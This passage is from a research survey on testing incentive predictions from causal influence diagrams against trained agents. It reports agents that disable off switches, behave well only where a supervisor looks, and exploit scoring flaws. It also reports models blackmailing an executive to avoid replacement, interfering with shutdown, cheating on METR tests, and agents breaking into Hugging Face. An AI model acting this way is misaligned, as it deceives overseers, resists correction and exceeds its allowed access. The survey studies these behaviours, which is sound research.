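All three theories give the same answer in an ordinary diagram with one decision. Given what the agent sees, its action depends only on its policy and its own random choice, so the action provides no further evidence about anything else. The theories can give different answers if another system runs the same program, or if a hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome.

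Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, two robots with the same program share a charging station, and each can take a half or a full charge. Each robot scores 3 if both take a half charge and 1 if both take a full charge. If only one takes a full charge, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. The robots make the same choice 95% of the time.

A full charge scores 1 point more whatever the other robot does, so a robot that follows causal decision theory takes it. A robot that follows evidential decision theory expects 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points from a half charge and 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 from a full one, so it takes the half charge. A robot that follows functional decision theory also takes the half charge, because changing the shared program would change what both robots do.

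In the second case, some robots have a hidden fault that makes them more likely to stop for an extra charge and to break down. A robot gains 1 point for the extra charge and loses 10 points if it breaks down. Of the robots that stop, 40% break down, compared with 10% of the others, but stopping doesn't cause any breakdowns.

| Decision theory | Shared charging station | Extra charge |
|---|---|---|
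| Causal | Full charge | Stop |
| Evidential | Half charge | Don't stop |
| Functional | Half charge | Stop |

A robot that follows evidential decision theory expects −3 if it stops and −1 if it doesn't. Defenders of that theory often reply that a robot aware of its own urge to stop already has the evidence about the fault, so stopping would give it no new evidence. If so, the robot should stop too, and the prediction depends on how much it knows about itself.

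Bellot and colleagues assume causal decision theory in their theorems, because they define the preference gap with interventions on the agent's action. An observer who was unsure which theory an agent followed would have to consider more possible choices, and the bounds would widen again. The usual prediction for a causal game relies on a similar assumption, since a Nash equilibrium holds the other agents' policies fixed when one agent considers a change. At the charging station, the prediction is that both robots will take a full charge, which would be wrong if they followed either of the other two theories.

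## Testing the predictions on trained agents

To find out how well a diagram predicts a trained system's behaviour, researchers have to change the incentive and see whether the behaviour changes too. Few researchers have tested predictions that came from a diagram. More often, researchers ran an experiment for another purpose, and readers have to work out afterwards what a diagram would have predicted. This is weaker evidence, because a reader who already knows the result can pick a diagram that fits it.

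### What a fair test requires

To test the claim that the recommender shows polarising posts because polarised users click more, an experimenter should first write down the prediction and what would count against it. They then train copies of the system on two sets of simulated users. The first set behaves as in the original example. The second differs only in that polarised users click no more often than moderate ones. With the second set, neutral posts earn 0.30 expected clicks and polarising posts 0.25, so a well-trained system should show neutral posts. If it still shows polarising posts, the claim about its reason is wrong or the training has failed.

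Training involves chance, so the experimenter has to compare rates over many runs. If 90 out of 100 systems polarise the ordinary users and 15 out of 100 polarise the others, the difference is 75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Detecting small differences in rare behaviour takes far more runs. To have an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 5% from one of 10%, the experimenter needs about 430 runs in each condition. Even if no harm occurs in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

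With language models, experimenters usually change the prompt, because retraining a large model for every condition costs too much. This tests how a trained model responds to the situation the prompt describes, which may differ from what its training rewarded. It also makes several other explanations for the results more likely.

| Other explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The instructions were unclear | Reword them, and ask the model separately what they require |
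| The model recognised that it was being tested | Compare more and less realistic versions of the same situation |
| The model was imitating a story from its training text | Change the story but keep the incentive, then keep the story but remove the incentive |

It is especially hard to rule out that a system knows it is being tested. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goals may behave well to avoid being modified. Such a system would still be responding to an incentive, but to show that incentive, a diagram of the test would need another path, from the system's behaviour through the developers' reaction to what the system can do later.

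### One environment, four learning algorithms

In the clearest test of predictions from diagrams, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen action may not be the one carried out, for example because a supervisor overrides it. An agent can avoid being overridden by steering towards situations where the supervisor doesn't intervene, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also choose a policy that looks acceptable to the supervisor.

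Langlois and Everitt worked out what each learning algorithm optimises and drew a diagram of that objective, even where the diagram differed from the true environment.

- *Q-learning* estimates future reward as if the agent's best action will always happen, so its diagram contains no overrides and the agent has no reason to avoid them.
- *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action that the agent's policy picks next, and therefore also ignores overrides.
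- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that actually happens next. It should avoid situations where it will be overridden later, but ignore an override of its current action.
- *Evolution strategies* try many policies and keep those that earn the most, so they should learn both ways of avoiding overrides.

In the main test, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. But before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which earns −3.

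The table shows what each algorithm learned in every one of 100 training runs. The average rewards follow from the rules of the game.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to act | What it does in simulation | What it tries to do in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | −2.6 |
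| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would earn 1.8 on average. The agent trained with evolution strategies earns more than that because it behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt prefer the two agents that earn the least, because the supervisor keeps catching them and so learns about the flaw.

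Langlois and Everitt also trained each algorithm 15 times in two small grid environments. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. The agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with the other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Some virtual Sarsa agents changed their behaviour towards the switch late in training, which the researchers attribute to instability in the learning process.

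These results count against a rival explanation that Leike and colleagues suggested in 2017, which was that an algorithm takes overrides into account if it is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns about the policy it is currently following. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, as predicted from the diagrams.

The test was not very demanding, however, because Langlois and Everitt had already proved what Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa would learn under suitable conditions, and Leike and colleagues had reported some of the behaviour in the grid environments. The more useful finding is that only evolution strategies learned to earn the most reward, although all four algorithms faced the same environment and rewards. A diagram of the environment alone would have given the wrong prediction for the other three.

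The experiments with MONA and with path-specific objectives also started from diagrams, and in both cases removing an incentive changed behaviour.

### Whether training finds the best policy

Most predictions from diagrams assume that training produces the best policy. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this assumption on language models by comparing their choices with the optimal ones. The agent has a familiar action that usually earns the reward. When that action fails, the agent must judge whether it was bad luck or a sign that circumstances have changed and it should switch to another action. An assistant faces the same problem when it remembers a user's address but the user may have moved.

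Before reinforcement learning, the models reproduced the hedging in their training data. Rewarding them for successful outcomes made them more decisive and moved their choices towards the optimal policy. They switched more often where switching helped and less often where it did not. But when the researchers made switching rare in the original training data, reinforcement learning made it rarer still, even where it would have helped, because rewards can reinforce only actions that the model takes.

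The recommender could fail to learn for the same reason. If each post it shows initially has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being polarising, and it trains on only 500 posts, there is a 61% chance that it never shows a polarising one. It would then keep showing neutral posts, even though polarising posts would get more clicks. A diagram may therefore predict a harmful action that never appears in testing but could become common if later training leads the system to try it.

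### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A diagram can also be wrong about what the system is trying to achieve. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to measure how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour. They compare the agent's choices with those of an imperfect maximiser, which picks action d with probability proportional to

exp(β × E[U | d])

Here U is the supposed utility and β represents how reliably the agent pursues it. With β at zero, the choice is random, and with a very large β, the agent almost always picks the best action. For a single decision with n options, the measure is

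max_β E[log π_β(D) − log(1/n)]

where π_β is the imperfect maximiser's policy and the average is over the agent's actual choices. In other words, it is how much better the best-fitting version of the goal predicts the agent's choices than random guessing does.

For example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its goal-directedness towards cheese is 0.19. This value would be 0.69 if the mouse always went towards the cheese and zero if it chose at random. A mouse that always went away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative and its behaviour would be just as predictable from the cheese's location.

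MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. They gave the agent policies that took random actions between 10% and 90% of the time. More random policies scored lower. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, even an optimal policy scored lower, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. These experiments check that the measure gives sensible scores, but they don't test whether an incentive causes a trained agent to act in a particular way.

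The recommender example shows why observing a system in one set of conditions is not enough to identify its goal. Suppose the recommender shows polarising posts 80% of the time. Its goal-directedness is 0.19 towards clicks and 0.19 towards polarised users, because polarising posts produce more of both. Now suppose that half the time it serves a second group of users. Polarising posts polarise only 20% of this group, and neutral posts earn more clicks from them. If the system can tell the groups apart and shows the second group neutral posts 80% of the time, its average goal-directedness is 0.16 towards clicks and only 0.06 towards polarised users. Its behaviour with the second group is therefore evidence that it is pursuing clicks.

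Some goals remain hard to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect its goal only through certain variables, it will seem at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the goal. A recommender whose posts affected clicks only by changing opinions would therefore seem at least as goal-directed towards opinions as towards clicks.

The measure also depends on which variables the researcher thinks to include. Using a language model's own text as the goal is uninformative, because any policy that always gives the same answer to the same prompt is perfectly goal-directed towards its own output. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment may help separate true goals from ones that just happen to fit, but leave this to future work.

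### Language models that stop short of their goal

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by calculating

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

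If random towers average 15 cm, a model using its full abilities would average 17 cm, and the model actually averages 16.5 cm, its score is 0.75. A weak model can still score 1 by using its full abilities.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first tested the model's ability to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it measured just as carefully. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or to build the towers despite distractions and actions that sometimes went wrong. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

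Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor tower without taking them.

A diagram of the task, which Everitt and colleagues did not draw, would show that extra measurements have value of information. If one block is 9 cm tall and another is 8 cm, the shorter block will seem taller about 20% of the time after one measurement of each, but less than 1% of the time after nine of each. An optimal agent that cared only about the tower would keep measuring, so the diagram makes the wrong prediction for most of these models.

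One explanation is that the diagram has the wrong utility. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which could conflict with careful measuring. In their experiments, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. But even with encouragement, the model performed well below what it was capable of.

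The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. But the evidence comes from one simple environment, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the environment's responses.

### Goal conflicts and threats of replacement

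*Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, comes closer to testing why a language model does harm. In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company. The emails show that an executive plans to replace the model and is having an affair, which gives the model a chance to blackmail him.

The researchers tested 16 models and varied two possible reasons for harmful behaviour: a goal conflict, in which the company was abandoning the goal it had given the model, and the threat of replacement. When both were present, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs. Either reason alone was enough to make some models act harmfully in at least one scenario. With neither, the models almost never acted harmfully.

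Lynch and colleagues did not use a causal influence diagram, but a simple one shows what is surprising about this result. If a model cares only about its assigned goal, its reason for blackmail lies on the path

blackmail → the model stays in use → its goal is achieved

The threat of replacement creates the first arrow, because without it the model has nothing to prevent. The goal conflict creates the second arrow, because a replacement with the same goal would pursue it just as well. Removing either should remove the reason for blackmail. But some models still blackmailed the executive when their replacement would have had the same goal. Either those models placed some value on staying in use, or something other than the incentive in this diagram led them to blackmail.

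The experiment does not show which. A model may have been completing a familiar story in which an AI system facing shutdown turns on its owners. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the models few alternatives to failure or harm and placed the important clues close together. They also found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 7% when it stated that it was being tested. This suggests that awareness of testing matters but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not control what the model believed. A model that had already decided against blackmail might have been more likely to describe the situation as a test.

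A later repeat produced much less harm. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used the blackmail scenario and one in which the model could leak confidential files to a competitor, mainly to test a way of structuring a model's ethical reasoning before it acts. The researchers recorded in advance that they expected the method to reduce harmful actions, and that the experiment could not measure the method's effect if no model did harm without it.

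Every model clearly refused to leak the files, with or without the method. In the blackmail scenario, some responses ran out of space before the model had finished reasoning, but these appeared to be refusals. The researchers conclude that a real test needs harder scenarios that are less widely known. Developers may have made newer models safer in general, or the models may have learned how to respond to these particular scenarios. A new scenario with the same incentives would help distinguish between these explanations.

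Tests of shutdown instructions raise the same problem. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and that the wording of the instructions affected how often they did so.

### Promising a model a reward

A more direct test is to tell a model that it will gain something by succeeding. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) mainly proposes a system in which personal AI assistants earn larger budgets and more permissions through good work, but it also reports 240 runs with real language models.

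Su wrote 60 tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, with answers that a program could check. Each task ran once in each of four conditions, which combined a neutral or persuasive prompt with ordinary or extra resources. The persuasive prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success.

| Resources | Tasks solved, neutral prompt | Tasks solved, persuasive prompt |
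|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 87% |
| Extra | 100% | 100% |

The persuasive prompt had no detectable effect (p = 0.62). This is weak evidence that promises don't work, because the models had little room to improve. Su reports that the models solved three of the four types of task every time, so only the 15 scheduling tasks could show a difference. With ordinary resources, the model solved 60% of these after the neutral prompt and 53% after the persuasive one. The model may also have already been performing at its best with the neutral prompt, or it may not have treated the promise as credible.

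Extra resources clearly helped, but the improvement doesn't show that the models responded to an incentive. In that condition, the more valuable tasks went to a different, more expensive model with a larger limit on its reasoning. Every task also got an outside check and a second attempt if the first failed. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. The abstract also slightly overstates the statistical evidence. It gives p = 0.008 for the rise from 60% to 100% on the scheduling tasks, but the detailed results give that figure for the persuasive prompt and 0.032 for the neutral one.

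Su also ran a larger simulation, in which the proposed system more than doubled the value produced per unit of cost. But the simulated agent follows a formula that sets its effort according to the rewards on offer, so the simulation assumes that agents respond to the rewards in this way, which an experiment would need to demonstrate.

Nothing in the tasks rewarded the models for doing harm. An experimenter could test a harmful incentive by offering the same bonus in two conditions, only one of which lets the model earn it by cheating, and comparing how often the model cheats in each.

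### Cheating outside these experiments

Current models sometimes cheat on tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

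A diagram of such a test would have a path from the model's actions to its score that bypasses doing the task properly. METR could therefore use the path test to see that cheating was possible, but not to predict how often it would happen. The two estimates also come from scoring the same behaviour in different ways, not from varying the model's incentives, so they don't show why the model cheated. It may have been pursuing a high score or misunderstood which methods the task allowed.

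Researchers have even less control when they investigate an incident afterwards. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

### Why there are so few experiments

Carey asked in 2024 why only a handful of later studies had used incentive concepts in experiments, and his thesis contains no such experiments. His main examples were the recommender trained with path-specific objectives and the conversations used to test GPT-4's intentions. Other researchers had proposed using the concepts to measure manipulation or audit systems for safety, but had not yet shown that this worked.

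One reason he gives is that experimenters need a lot of causal knowledge, such as how users' preferences would develop naturally, and data on this may be expensive to collect. A company also has little reason to pay for the work if the redesigned system might perform worse than the original.

Researchers might be able to get the causal knowledge from the system itself. Carey suggests testing whether advanced systems contain causal models, as researchers have begun to do with systems that play chess and Othello, and finding ways to extract them. But even a system with an accurate model may lack the information required to apply the incentive definitions. The theorem that robust agents must learn a causal model covers only the effects of interventions, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on a nested counterfactual. Carey sees less reason to expect a system to have learned such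 counterfactuals, because they describe situations that can never happen.

The predictions are harder to test on language models. The designer of a small simulated agent can write down its reward, change one arrow in its influence diagram and retrain it 100 times. Doing this with the largest language models would be too expensive, and it is unclear what the utility node should contain because their training combines many objectives. Most experiments on language models change the prompt instead, perhaps because this is cheap.

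### Which predictions have held up

The table separates predictions that researchers derived from a diagram before an experiment from those that one can only reconstruct afterwards.

| Prediction | Derived from a diagram beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What an algorithm optimises determines whether its agents avoid being overridden | Yes | Correct in three small environments |
| A shorter horizon prevents reward hacking that takes several steps | Yes | Correct in three experiments, unless approval depended on results |
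| Removing the incentive to change users' preferences reduces the change | Yes | Correct, but some change remained |
| A language model keeps measuring while this helps with its assigned task | No | Wrong for most models tested |
| A model that cares only about its assigned goal does not resist a replacement with the same goal | No | Some models resisted, so they either had another goal or did not act on the incentive |
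| Promising a reward makes a language model more successful | No | No detectable effect, but the test was weak |

The successes mostly come from cases where researchers controlled the training and knew the reward, while the failures come from finished language models, where researchers had only the assigned task as a guess at the model's utility. This pattern may also arise because researchers who design a system to illustrate a theory choose cases where the theory works and are less likely to publish experiments that fail.

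None of these studies tests whether the size of an incentive predicts how often a language model will act on it. A researcher could test this by calculating how large the gain from a harmful action must be to make it worthwhile, then varying the gain above and below that threshold. In the recommender, the threshold is reached when polarising posts polarise 30% of users. If the diagram is right, systems should usually show polarising posts when the share of users polarised in training is just above 30%, and neutral posts when it is just below.
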